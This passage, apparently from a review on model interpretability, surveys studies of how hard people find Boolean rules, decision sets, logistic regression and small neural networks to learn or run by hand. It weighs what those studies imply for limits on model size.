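People were less accurate on rules with longer formulas, and more accurate on Up versions than on Down versions by a roughly constant amount. Feldman described a simple empirical "law" in which a rule's difficulty is "directly proportional" to its Boolean complexity.

The table shows how closely each family's results followed a straight line, with the two versions averaged. R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean every point fell exactly on the line.

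| Features | Objects in smaller class | Types of rule | Viewing time | Participants | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 seconds | 20 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 seconds | 22 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 seconds | 27 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 seconds | 44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 15 seconds | 45 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 20 seconds | 57 | 0.52 |

Each of the two values of 0.98 comes from only three types of rule. Even if difficulty were unrelated to formula length, three points would lie that close to a sloping line about one time in eleven. The family with 19 types is a much better test, and formula length accounted for about half of the variation in that family.

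For Shepard and colleagues' family of rules, formula length fitted Feldman's results well, with an R-squared of 0.88. However, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) point out in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* that Feldman's data did not exactly reproduce the original order of difficulty.

Counting the Up and Down versions separately, there were 76 sets of results. Formula length and version together explained about half of the variation among them (R-squared 0.50). Chance would almost never produce a relationship that strong in so many results. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, version alone explained almost 20% of the variation. Since Feldman varied length and version independently, this leaves roughly 30% for length. Length explains more of the variation if we exclude the Down versions, where the results were more erratic. Vigo calculated that Feldman's complexity values alone explain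 45% of the variation in the remaining 41 sets.

The experiments support a weaker claim than "directly proportional" suggests, which is that people tend to find rules harder to learn as their shortest formulas get longer. If difficulty were strictly proportional to length, an eight-literal rule would be twice as hard as a four-literal rule, and any two rules with six literals would be equally hard. But half of the variation in difficulty has some other source. Feldman noted that much of this unexplained variation was in the four-feature families and in the Down versions, and attributed it to unknown processing factors and strategies that needed further study.

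Comparing accuracy between families is also risky, as Feldman warned. The families had different participants and different viewing times, and the times made them only approximately equal in difficulty. They also differ in how well someone can score without learning anything. When 2 of 16 amoebas belong to a species, someone who presses "no" every time gets 14 right, or 88%. When 4 of 8 belong, the same strategy scores 50%. A score of 85% could therefore reflect good learning in the second case and none in the first.

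These differences between families probably lower the overall fit somewhat, because scores can vary across families for reasons unrelated to length. But they can't account for all of the unexplained variation, since the fit was also modest within the two largest four-feature families, which contain 25 of the 41 types.

### What the results imply for a size limit

Accuracy fell gradually as formulas got longer. Feldman neither found nor proposed a number of literals beyond which people suddenly failed. Turning these results into a maximum model size, as some machine-learning researchers have done, requires deciding how many errors are acceptable.

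Average accuracy can decline gradually as rules get longer even if each person has a sharp limit. Suppose one person can learn rules of up to five literals but none longer, and others have limits of six, seven or eight. Their average accuracy would decline gradually. To find out whether individuals have such limits, researchers would have to test each person on many rules of each length and plot each person's results separately.

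The rules were also small by the standards of machine learning. With at most four features and at most four objects in the smaller class, none could need more than 16 literals, whereas a decision set with ten rules of four conditions each has 40 literals. We can't infer from the results how hard such a model would be. The linear trend in accuracy can't continue forever, because guessing gets about half the answers right.

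Feldman's rules were also exact, with yes/no features and no exceptions. Feldman saw the next step as reconciling the finding with theories of more realistic categories, such as those based on typical examples. Twenty-six years later, *Simplicity and complexity of probabilistically defined concepts* (2026) noted that researchers had still studied the preference for simplicity almost entirely with exact rules. Decision sets and small trees with yes/no features resemble the rules in the experiments, but models that add up weights or use continuous measurements, such as age or blood pressure, resemble them much less.

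The most important difference from simulating a model is that participants never saw a rule. They had 10 to 20 seconds to work one out from the pictures, and then had to remember it while judging 8 or 16 amoebas. Someone who made mistakes might have failed to find the rule, forgotten it, or applied it wrongly, and the score doesn't show which. Participants could also succeed without a rule by memorising the two, three or four amoebas in the smaller class, because the test amoebas were the same ones they had just studied.

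Shepard and colleagues' later studies removed part of this difficulty by showing all the objects together with their correct groups. Participants had to remember the category and state a rule for it. The order of difficulty was the same, so it does not depend on learning by trial and error. But participants still had to find the rule themselves.

Feldman's own explanation is also about finding rules. He proposes that people succeed to the extent that they can compress a set of examples into something shorter. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) likewise presents the result as part of an answer to how people learn categories from examples. However, people may not end up with the shortest formula. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which participants learned how the positions of three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of the participants' descriptions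 of what they had learned were the shortest possible formulas.

Type VI was the hardest rule to learn, but it is easy to apply once it is written down. With the formula a(b'c + bc') + a'(b'c' + bc) on paper, a person can classify an object by looking at each feature once. If a is yes, b is no and c is yes, only the first half of the formula applies, b'c is true, and the object is a member. A reader who is told that members have an even number of the three features doesn't need the formula.

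## Corrections and rivals to Boolean complexity

Feldman's approximate methods left the formulas for two of Shepard and colleagues' six types longer than necessary, as anyone can confirm by listing the objects each formula picks out. The corrected lengths no longer match the order in which people find the types difficult.

### Two formulas that were too long

We can write each object as three digits for a, b and c, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that 001 is the object with only c. Feldman's formula for Type III is a'(bc)' + ab'c. The first part covers every object without a except 011, which leaves 000, 001 and 010. The second part adds 101.

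This formula groups the three members without a and then specifies every feature of 101. Pairing members that differ in only one feature gives a shorter formula. The objects 000 and 010 differ only in b, so a'c' covers both. The objects 001 and 101 differ only in a, so b'c covers both. The formula a'c' + b'c therefore picks out the same four objects with four literals instead of six.

Type III has no shorter formula. Each of the three features matters for some object, so a formula with three literals would have to use each feature exactly once. Any such formula made from "and", "or" and "not" is true of an odd number of the eight objects, but Type III has four members.

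The members of Type IV are the objects that lack at least two of the three features: 000, 001, 010 and 100. Feldman's formula is a'(bc)' + ab'c'. The a in the second part is unnecessary, because an object with neither b nor c is a member whether or not it has a. Removing it leaves five literals. Since (bc)' equals b' + c', the result can be written as a'(b' + c') + b'c'. The first part covers 000, 001 and 010, and the second covers 100 and repeats 000, which does not change the set.

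In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) pointed out that some of Feldman's values for the six types were wrong. Vigo used a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way of shortening formulas by merging members that differ in one feature. The table shows the published values, the corrected values and the average errors that Nosofsky and colleagues recorded. Its fifth column gives the shortest length when formulas can also use "exactly one of".

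| Type | Members | Published literals | Corrected literals | Literals with "exactly one of" | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24–30 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 24–30 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 24–30 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 57 |

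Types II and III now tie at four literals, although people made about twice as many errors on Type III. People found Types III, IV and V about equally hard, but these three no longer tie.

Vigo later reported that 9 of Feldman's 41 values were too high. With better values, formula length explained 42% of the variation in accuracy across the 41 types, down from 45%. Longer rules were still generally harder, but the exact match with the six types had depended on formulas that were too long.

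### Why the longer formulas may fit people better

Feldman's formulas for Types III, IV and V all begin with a'(bc)', which covers all but one of the objects where a is no. Each formula then adds one other object, which is 101 for Type III, 100 for Type IV and 111 for Type V. Described this way, the three types are equally complicated, and people also found them equally complicated.

People may well learn the rules in roughly this form. In RULEX, a model that Nosofsky and two colleagues proposed in 1994, a learner tries simple rules first and then memorises exceptions. For Types III, IV and V, the learner would end up with the rule "a is no" and two exceptions.

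Later researchers applied a new shortening procedure to all 253 rule types in Feldman's catalogue and revised the complexity of 148. In their new learning experiments, participants often used rules that were longer than the minimum, and the order in which RULEX tries hypotheses could explain which rules they used.

A person who reads a model works from the rule as written, but a program that always prints the shortest formula may give readers a form they would not have chosen. A guard might prefer "members only, with these two exceptions" to a shorter formula that mixes all the features.

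### How the permitted connectives change the count

Boolean complexity allows only "and", "or" and "not". Everyday language has other ways to combine conditions, such as "one or the other but not both", which logicians call exclusive or and write as ⊕. Type II requires a and b to have the same value, so we can write it as (a ⊕ b)', using two literals instead of four. This makes Type II shorter than Type III, which seems necessary to match the data on human learning.

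Exclusive or (⊕) also shortens Type VI. The formula a ⊕ b ⊕ c is true when an odd number of features are yes, so its negation gives Type VI in three literals. Type V becomes a' ⊕ bc, which also has three. Types III and IV stay at four and five, so Type VI, the hardest type to learn, now has a shorter formula than two types that people learn much more easily.

*Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) shows how much the length of a category's shortest description can depend on the connectives available. Four yes/no features give 16 kinds of object and so 65,536 possible categories. A language with nine connectives can express each category in at most eight symbols. With only "not both", some categories need sixteen symbols, and with only "or" and "not", some need thirty-five.

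It is hard to infer which connectives people use from which rules they learn easily. Carcassi and Szymanik tested this kind of inference in 2023 with simulated learners, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that it identified the right set of connectives in well under one percent of the simulated experiments. It worked only with few connectives, a strong preference for simple rules and a favourable experimental design. Real learners may also differ in the connectives they use, which would make the task harder.

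Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik prefer to measure complexity by how quickly neural networks learn a meaning, because this doesn't require choosing connectives first. Their main evidence concerns quantifiers, words and phrases such as "most" and "at least 4". Networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". The first is monotone, meaning roughly that a true sentence stays true when we replace one of its terms with a broader one (or, for other quantifiers, a narrower one). For example, if most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like going outdoors. Across many quantifiers, ease of learning predicted how monotone a quantifier was much better than formula length did.

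The quantifiers came out in largely the same order for two quite different kinds of neural network. But the two researchers accept that results for arbitrary categories would differ between learners, and they consider finding out where the results match to be the main open problem. They also aim to explain why languages have words for some meanings and not others. A network's learning speed is weak evidence of how long a person needs to apply a written rule, so the result about connectives is more useful here.

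### Weighing many formulas at once

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues, 2008) proposed a theory in which learners consider many formulas and believe each to some degree. Its model, Rational Rules, uses formulas in disjunctive normal form and scores each on its simplicity and how well it fits the examples.

A formula's simplicity score is its prior probability, which is how plausible it is before the learner has seen any examples. The model calculates this by treating the formula as the result of random choices, such as whether to add another condition and which feature to use. Longer formulas need more choices, so their prior probability falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols. The researchers had no reason to prefer particular probabilities for the choices, so they averaged over all possible values.

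The score for fit allows for some examples being flukes. If a formula gets Q examples wrong, the model multiplies its prior by e^(−bQ), where a larger b means that the learner is less willing to dismiss an example. The learner's belief in a formula is then proportional to

prior × e^(−bQ).

The paper works through an example of nine objects with four features each. Five of the objects belong to the category. The rule "the first feature is no" gets seven of the nine right. The longer rule "the first and third features are no, or the second and fourth are no" gets all nine right, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower. When b is 1, two mistakes reduce the short rule's score by a factor of only about seven, so the short rule is still much more probable. When b is 6, they reduce it by a factor of about 160,000, which makes the longer rule more probable. Even then, the learner gives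 the longer rule a probability of only about 6%, compared with 3% for the short one, and spreads the rest over other formulas.

Seeing the same examples several times has the same effect as multiplying b by the number of repetitions. The model therefore predicts that learners start with simple, imperfect rules and move to longer ones with practice.

Rational Rules also gives formulas of equal length different priors, with higher priors for those that reuse a feature instead of adding another. Type II, written as a'b' + ab, uses two features, and Type III, written as a'c' + b'c, uses three. Working through the model's equation gives Type II a prior about a third higher than Type III's. This correctly favors Type II, but the advantage is small compared with the large difference in people's errors.

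Goodman and colleagues report that their model agrees well with human judgements in several well-known experiments, for individuals as well as averages, and again with a broad set of seven-feature categories. They chose b from only eight values, so they had little room to adjust the model to the data. They also favour the idea that each person holds just one or a few formulas, drawn at random according to these probabilities.

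The theory explains what people conclude from examples. It does not assign a fixed difficulty to a rule, because the difficulty depends on which examples people see and how often they see them.

### Measuring a category without a formula

Vigo's 2009 measure avoids the choice of connectives by using only the members of a category. It reverses one feature in every member and counts how many of the resulting objects are still members. If most are, the feature makes little difference to membership and the category is more regular.

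In Type III, reversing a turns 000, 001, 010 and 101 into 100, 101, 110 and 001. Two of these four, 101 and 001, are members, so the score for a is 1/2. The scores for b and c are also 1/2. Vigo combines the scores by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root, which gives √(3/4), or about 0.87. The complexity of a category is then

number of members ÷ (1 + combined score).

For Type III, the measure is 4 ÷ 1.87, or 2.14. The values for Types I to VI are 1.66, 2, 2.14, 2.14, 2.34 and 4. Type II is now easier than Type III, and Types III, IV and V are close together. The measure also makes "a or b" harder than "a and b", at 1.54 against 1, partly because "a or b" has three members and "a and b" has one.

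Vigo's measure explained 64% of the variation in accuracy on the 41 types that Feldman studied, compared with 42% for corrected formula length. The advantage is less clear when we include the versions in which the category is the larger class. Across all 76 sets of results, Vigo's measure explained 42% of the variation, while Feldman's formula lengths and the version together explained about half. This comparison somewhat favours Feldman because it uses two predictors for his account and only one for Vigo's.

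Vigo stresses that the measure has no adjustable parameters, but Vigo still had some freedom in choosing the equation. An exponential version explained 58% of the variation instead of 64%. Vigo tested both versions on data that Feldman had already published, so a new set of rules would be a stronger test.

The measure also gives strange results for larger models. In a model with twenty yes/no features, half of the possible inputs (524,288) satisfy the rule "a is yes", and the rule's complexity is about 98,000. Only one input satisfies a rule that requires all twenty features to be yes, and that rule's complexity is 1. The measure therefore rates the one-condition rule as far more complex, though people would not find it harder to follow. Vigo tested the measure on rules with at most four features, where category size varies much less, so its success there doesn't justify using it to set a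 size limit.

Feldman also moved from Boolean complexity to a measure called algebraic complexity. It breaks a category into regularities, such as "if an object is red, it is not a square", and gives more weight to regularities that involve more features. Unlike Boolean complexity, it works for features with more than two values. *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) tested it with red, blue and yellow triangles, squares and circles. Fourteen undergraduates each studied 54 categories for 15 or 20 seconds and then classified all nine objects from memory.

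Accuracy fell as algebraic complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variation for categories that split the objects three and six, and 11% for those that split them four and five. These percentages appear to come from individual participants' scores, so complexity poorly predicts how well a particular person will do on a particular rule. Individual scores vary far more than the group averages behind Vigo's figures, so the low percentages don't show that this measure is worse than Vigo's.

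Many theories predict the order of difficulty of the six types, so predicting it correctly cannot settle which measure is right. Another prediction to test is that people learn "and" more easily than "or", but this also has several explanations. The linguist Pertsova built a learner with no memory that predicts it too. Her learner also predicts that difficulty depends on whether people learn one category and its opposite or two categories with their own names, whereas the formula lengths in the table are the same in both cases.

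### How long people take to apply a learned rule

Measures of learning mix the effort of finding a rule with the effort of using it. Bradmetz and Mathy (2008) came closer to separating the two in *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use*. They ran three experiments, with 65, 49 and 84 undergraduates, who learned rules with two or three features. The researchers then measured how long the students took to classify each object.

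In one account, learning is compressing examples into a rule, and classifying is decompressing that rule. In the account's model of working memory, separate units supply information about an object until its category is certain. An object that needs more information should therefore take longer to classify, even when the rule is the same. The version of the model that best fitted the response times handled information one piece at a time in a fixed order. It also did better than a model in which people compare each object with remembered examples.

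A rule's complexity can be measured by how many features a person must check instead of by the length of its formula. Suppose a person always checks the features in the same order, chosen to suit the rule, and stops as soon as the answer is certain. Type I takes one check and Type II takes two. In Types III, IV and V, half of the objects take two checks and half take three, for an average of 2.5. Type VI always takes three. This count puts the six types in the order of difficulty that Shepard and colleagues found, including the tie among Types III, IV and V, and it doesn't depend on any choice of connectives.

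The types also differ much less in number of checks than in formula length. Type VI's formula has ten literals and Type I's has one, but Type VI takes only three times as many checks. If the next feature to check can depend on the last answer, as in the museum rule's decision tree, Type III takes two checks for every object.

Response times for learned rules are better evidence about simulation than learning scores, because the participants already had a rule to apply. They still had to recall it, though, and the rules used at most three features, so nobody had to work through a long one. The experiments support counting the work for each input, but they don't show how many steps people can follow.

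### Working memory and learning the six types

If limited working memory makes long rules hard to learn, people with more working memory should learn them better. In 2011 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky measured participants' working-memory capacity and then had them learn Shepard and colleagues' six types. *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* (Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues, 2017) reports that people with higher capacity tended to make fewer errors on all six types. In Lewandowsky's experiment, Type II was only very slightly easier than Types III to V.

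The result fits the idea that working memory matters, but it is not evidence of a cut-off. Type I has a single condition, well within Cowan's limit of about four chunks, yet people with higher capacity made fewer errors on it too. Perhaps they also pay closer attention, or keep better track of which rules they have already eliminated.

Lloyd and colleagues explored the second possibility with a computer model that learns by comparing several candidate rules, each a small decision tree. They treated working-memory capacity as the number of candidates the learner can consider at once. More candidates led to faster learning, though the benefit was small beyond about twenty. In this model, extra capacity helps the learner search for a rule, which someone reading an interpretable model doesn't have to do.

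*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025) cites other studies in which people with higher working memory capacity learned different kinds of category better, whether they attended to a few features or memorised whole examples. The evidence is mixed on whether capacity predicts who will look for rules. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2023) notes that, where researchers find a link between working memory and learning, working memory usually explains only a moderate part of the differences between learners. A person's memory score would therefore be a poor guide to the largest rule that person could learn.

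### Choosing a limit in literals

Longer rules are generally harder to learn, even after the corrections to Feldman's formulas. But no one has established which way of counting literals correctly measures difficulty, so any limit stated in literals depends on choices that the data do not settle. Suppose a designer allows at most four literals. Only Types I and II qualify under Feldman's published values, while Type III also qualifies under the corrected ones. If the designer permits "exactly one of" in rules, every type except Type IV qualifies, including Type VI, on which people made about twice as many errors as on Type IV.

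## Decision sets: which kinds of added length slow readers down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave people a complete decision set and asked them only to check a case against it, whereas Feldman's participants had to find the rule first. Lage and colleagues then extended the study to forward simulation and counterfactual questions. Both studies measured which kinds of added length made the rules slower or harder to use.

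### Recipes and medicines for aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had inferred what each alien in a group liked to eat in different settings, such as at weekends or when laughing. In a second version, it had inferred which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Every question involved a different alien, which discouraged participants from carrying anything over from earlier questions.

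The screen showed the decision set, facts about the alien, and a dictionary that listed the foods or drugs in each group. Conditions were in blue and outputs in orange. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble those a program might learn.

Here is a small decision set based on a sample question from Narayanan and colleagues, with a third line added:

- checking the news or coughing → windy
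- weekend and windy → fruit and grains
- weekend and laughing → vegetables or spices

Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. Here, "windy" is a named intermediate concept that stands for "checking the news or coughing", so it is true of this alien. The second line therefore applies, and the alien wants a fruit and a grain.

In the simulation task, participants chose foods that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they saw a meal, such as an apple and rice, and said whether it would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they saw a meal and a change to one of the facts, and said whether the alien's satisfaction would change. For example, if this alien were laughing instead of coughing, "windy" would no longer be true and the third line would apply. The apple and rice contain no vegetables or spices, so the alien would no longer be satisfied. A reader has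 to go through the rules twice to answer.

We can also write the same rules without the name by changing the second line to "weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains" and removing the first line.

### What the researchers varied

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments with recipes and the same three with medicines, recruiting 150 people for each. Every participant took part in one experiment and answered all three kinds of question.

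One experiment varied the size of the decision set, using 2, 5 or 10 lines with 2 or 5 output terms per line, such as "fruit" and "grains". The researchers lengthened the outputs because readers can skim the conditions for the ones that matter but have to read the relevant output in full.

Another experiment used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, either named or written out wherever they applied. Each set had four lines, plus one line for every named concept. Participants needed all the concepts to reach the answer.

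The last experiment varied how many times the alien's conditions appeared in a six-line set, from 2 to 5. When a condition appears in many lines, a reader has to consider more lines before finding the one that applies.

Narayanan and colleagues had used a similar design with only the verification task. Their sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines, 1 to 5 concepts, or 1 to 5 repetitions.

### The cost in seconds

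The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The 2018 figures are from Narayanan and colleagues, and the 2019 figures are from Lage and colleagues.

| Change | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
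| One more line | 3.8* | 3.3* | 1.0 | 1.2* |
| One more output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4* |
| One more concept | 8.4* | 4.6* | 5.9* | 6.0* |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3* | −11.8* | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition | 2.4* | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the 2019 study, going from 2 lines to 10 added only about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. The difference probably has more to do with how much of the text people had to use than with its length. Most lines in a ten-line set don't apply to a given alien, and the blue conditions made those lines easy to skip, whereas every added concept was another step toward the answer. The results therefore suggest that a reader's time depends more on the work a case requires than on the size of the model, which is also the reasoning behind counting operations.

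Repetition had no significant effect in the 2019 study and a fairly small one in the 2018 study. Lage and colleagues noted that machine-learning researchers have worked to reduce overlap between rules, and suggested they might do better to limit length and the number of new concepts.

The type of question often mattered more than the size of the set. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people generally got more of them wrong. Verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation questions. The researchers suggested that people doing either task first simulated the model and then did an extra check.

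Participants also rated how hard each question was, and they mostly rated the questions that took longer as harder. This may be partly because everyone received $3 however long they took, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay.

### A mix-up between recipes and medicines

The text of the 2019 report says that more lines and more output terms significantly slowed people only in the recipe experiment, but its table shows this effect only in the medicine experiment.

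The table is right. The researchers ran 66 tests and corrected for that number, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect, is below about 0.0008. The effect of extra lines was therefore significant for medicines (p-value about 0.00001) but not for recipes (about 0.003). An earlier workshop paper by Lage and colleagues covers only the recipe experiments, and its figures match the recipe column of the later table, so the column headings are not swapped.

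The text appears to swap the two domains in three other places. The conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), has the same contradiction. The contradiction makes little practical difference, because an extra line slowed readers by about a second in both domains.

### No failure point within ten lines

None of the variations in the 2019 study significantly changed accuracy. People took more time with longer decision sets, but they could use sets of every size tested. The largest had ten lines with five output terms each, for a total of 50. That is far more than the four or seven items people can hold in working memory, so neither number works as a size limit for a rule set that people can look at while using it.

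These estimates weren't significant, but they were precise enough to limit how large an effect the study could plausibly have missed. A calculation from the published coefficients and p-values suggests that accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points for recipes and two for medicines between 2 and 10 lines. These figures combine the three tasks, so accuracy could have fallen more in one of them.

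Output length came closest to having a significant effect on accuracy. When the number of output terms rose from 2 to 5, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 30% in both domains, but neither drop was significant after the correction.

In the 2018 study, accuracy fell as length increased. Narayanan and colleagues described the effect as small, and it was statistically significant only for medicines, but it may have been larger than it looks. The paper presents its accuracy figures as coefficients from a logistic regression, which would make the effect of each line tiny. Coefficients that small could not have reached the reported significance levels with so few answers, so the figures are almost certainly changes in the proportion of correct answers. If so, going from 2 lines to 10 lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points for medicines and 9 for recipes. This decline is gradual,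 but it is large enough to matter to someone choosing a model's size.

Even if errors don't limit the size of a decision set, reading time might. The conference paper contrasts a decision set of 5 rules with one of 5,000. At about one second per line, the larger set would take around an hour and a half for each case. No one has tested whether the time per line stays constant over such a long set, and readers would surely get tired. But even if they made no mistakes, few people would call an hour and a half the "reasonable time" in Lipton's definition.

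### Who took part and under what conditions

Of the 900 people recruited in 2019, only 367 met the inclusion criteria. Participants had to answer all three questions correctly in one of two practice rounds. The researchers also excluded six people who passed but later spent more than five minutes on a single question.

The two 2019 papers explain the exclusions differently. The longer report says the practice questions filtered out many people who were rushing to get paid. The conference paper says the models and tasks were probably hard for laypeople, since the researchers designed them for expert users. If the second explanation is right, many ordinary readers had trouble before the main experiment began, and the finding that accuracy held up would apply only to people already good at following rules.

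The 2018 study gives this worry some support. It kept 452 of its 600 recruits (75%, compared with 41% in 2019), and accuracy fell with length in this less selectively chosen group. However, the studies also used different tasks and decision sets, so participant selection may not explain the difference.

The results also depend on the instructions. Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people could slow down on hard questions, and the difficulty showed up in their response times. When the researchers asked people in pilot studies to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people guessed when time was running out. A decision set that an analyst can follow at a desk may therefore be too long for a nurse with a queue of patients.

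Participants could also look at the rules and the dictionary throughout, so the results say nothing about how many lines someone could memorise.

Another weakness is that the researchers wrote only one decision set for each combination of sizes. They reused its logical structure, with different words, across the three tasks and for both recipes and medicines. If the ten-line set was unusually easy for its length, it would have been easy in both domains. Agreement between the domains shows that the subject matter made little difference, but not that other ten-line sets would give the same result.

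### Why naming a concept made readers slower

People were faster when concepts were written out than when they were named, by 12 to 15 seconds in 2018 and 8 to 13 seconds in 2019. Both groups of researchers had expected named concepts to be faster to use.

Each named concept needs a line to define it, which explains part of the delay. The sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. At the extra time per line found in 2018, three lines would add about 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. At the 2019 figure, they would add only about 3 seconds, so naming must have slowed people in some other way too. Lage and colleagues suggested that the definitions made the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work out an answer from one long line than from two short ones.

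Participants had little opportunity to benefit from chunking, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that chunking lets people remember more. They had never seen "windy" used to mean "checking the news or coughing", and had to look up its definition. The rules were also on screen, so participants had little need to remember more.

Naming didn't make the rules much shorter either. In the 2019 study, each named concept appeared only twice outside its definition. Writing out a two-condition concept twice takes four terms. Naming it also takes four, two in the definition and one for each use. With ten uses, writing it out would take twenty terms and naming it would take twelve.

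Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested a case where an added concept saved much more. They gave 78 students short logic programs about family relations and asked which people the relations held between. Defining "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father" took eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions. Defining "parent" first cut this to five, but the added concept did not help in general. It came closest to helping with "great-grandparent", when the program used meaningless names and students answered the questions before trying to name the relation, but this effect was not quite significant. However, the added concept always had the meaningless name "p1", so students had to work out that it meant "parent".

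Meaningful names may make more difference. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, showed 113 people, most of them experienced programmers, six short mathematical functions and asked them to name each one according to what it did. Each function came in three versions. One used a single long expression, another split it into steps with names like "tmp1", and the third gave those steps meaningful names such as "mean".

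For the hardest function, which checked whether a triangle had a right angle, 31% of answers were correct with the long expression and 73% with meaningful names. The version with meaningless names fell in between. For two other functions, splitting the expression into steps with meaningless names seemed to make people slightly less accurate than leaving it whole. For the easiest functions, the versions differed little.

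These results suggest that a named concept is most useful when the logic is hard and the name already means something to the reader. But Cates and colleagues asked people what a function was for, and a step called "mean" is a strong hint that the function calculates a variance. Someone who only has to carry out the steps would probably benefit less from the names.

Grouping conditions without naming the group may also help. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens from memory. Some explanations mentioned only the example's own habitat ("water"), while others grouped the habitats that led to the same result ("water or mud"). People who saw the grouped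 explanations classified the new specimens more accurately. However, those explanations also told them that mud led to the same result as water. This extra information could account for the better scores even if grouping did not make the rule easier to use.

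## Running decision trees, linear models and small neural networks by hand

Someone using a decision set only has to check which conditions are true. Linear models and neural networks also require arithmetic, where one slip can change the output. Slack and colleagues had people run decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, a common kind of linear model, and compared how often they got the right answer with each.

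The researchers recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and paid each of them $3.50. Every participant received one model of each kind, in random order, and worked out whether each model's output for a given input was yes or no. The researchers then changed one number in the input slightly and asked for the new output. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who got a simple addition question right and said they had made a full effort.

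The inputs were two, three or five numbers labelled with letters, so participants couldn't rely on subject knowledge. The researchers had planned to use up to ten numbers, but people in a pilot study took too long. They also made the data simple enough for every kind of model to classify new cases perfectly, so if people found the trees easier, it couldn't be because the trees were less accurate.

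### Flow charts and worksheets

Participants saw each tree as a flow chart. For logistic regression, they had a worksheet with a blank for every step. They multiplied each number in the input by its weight, added up the products and then added a constant. Next they put the total into the formula

1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)),

which gives a number between 0 and 1. They answered yes if the result was at least 0.5. The instructions explained how to type the formula into Google.

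Participants did not need this formula to get a yes or a no. Its result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have checked whether the total was negative. The worksheets therefore made logistic regression a little longer than necessary.

A neural network repeats this kind of calculation many times. Each unit in the first layer calculates a weighted total of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The units in the next layer do the same with those results. Participants had a separate page for each layer. Slack and colleagues describe their networks as having one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they print has two such layers.

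We can count the multiplications, additions and other steps on worksheets laid out like the printed ones. Logistic regression takes 9 steps with two inputs and 15 with five, while a neural network takes 47 and 65. Even the two-input network needs about three times as many steps as the five-input logistic regression.

For the changed input, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones, so they had to find a shortcut or do the work elsewhere. The printed network worksheet, which changes the first input from −85 to −89, has a shortcut. The three units in the second layer originally had totals of about −221, −85 and −0.8, which all became zero. The first two totals are too far below zero for such a small change to matter, and the third doesn't depend on the inputs because its weights are zero, so the output must still be "no". But to see this, a reader has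 to understand how the network works as well as how to fill in the blanks.

### How many people got the right answers

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

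The researchers chose the inputs so that half of the correct answers were yes and half of the changes altered the output. Someone who guessed on either question, or who always said the change made no difference, would therefore get half of the answers right.

People did significantly better with decision trees than with logistic regression or neural networks on every measure. The difference between logistic regression and neural networks was significant for the changed input and for both together, but not for the original input. On the changed input, people's answers for neural networks were not significantly better than guessing.

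The percentages overstate how many people could run the models, because guesses are often right. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, the results for the original input imply that about 54% of people worked it out for trees, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for neural networks.

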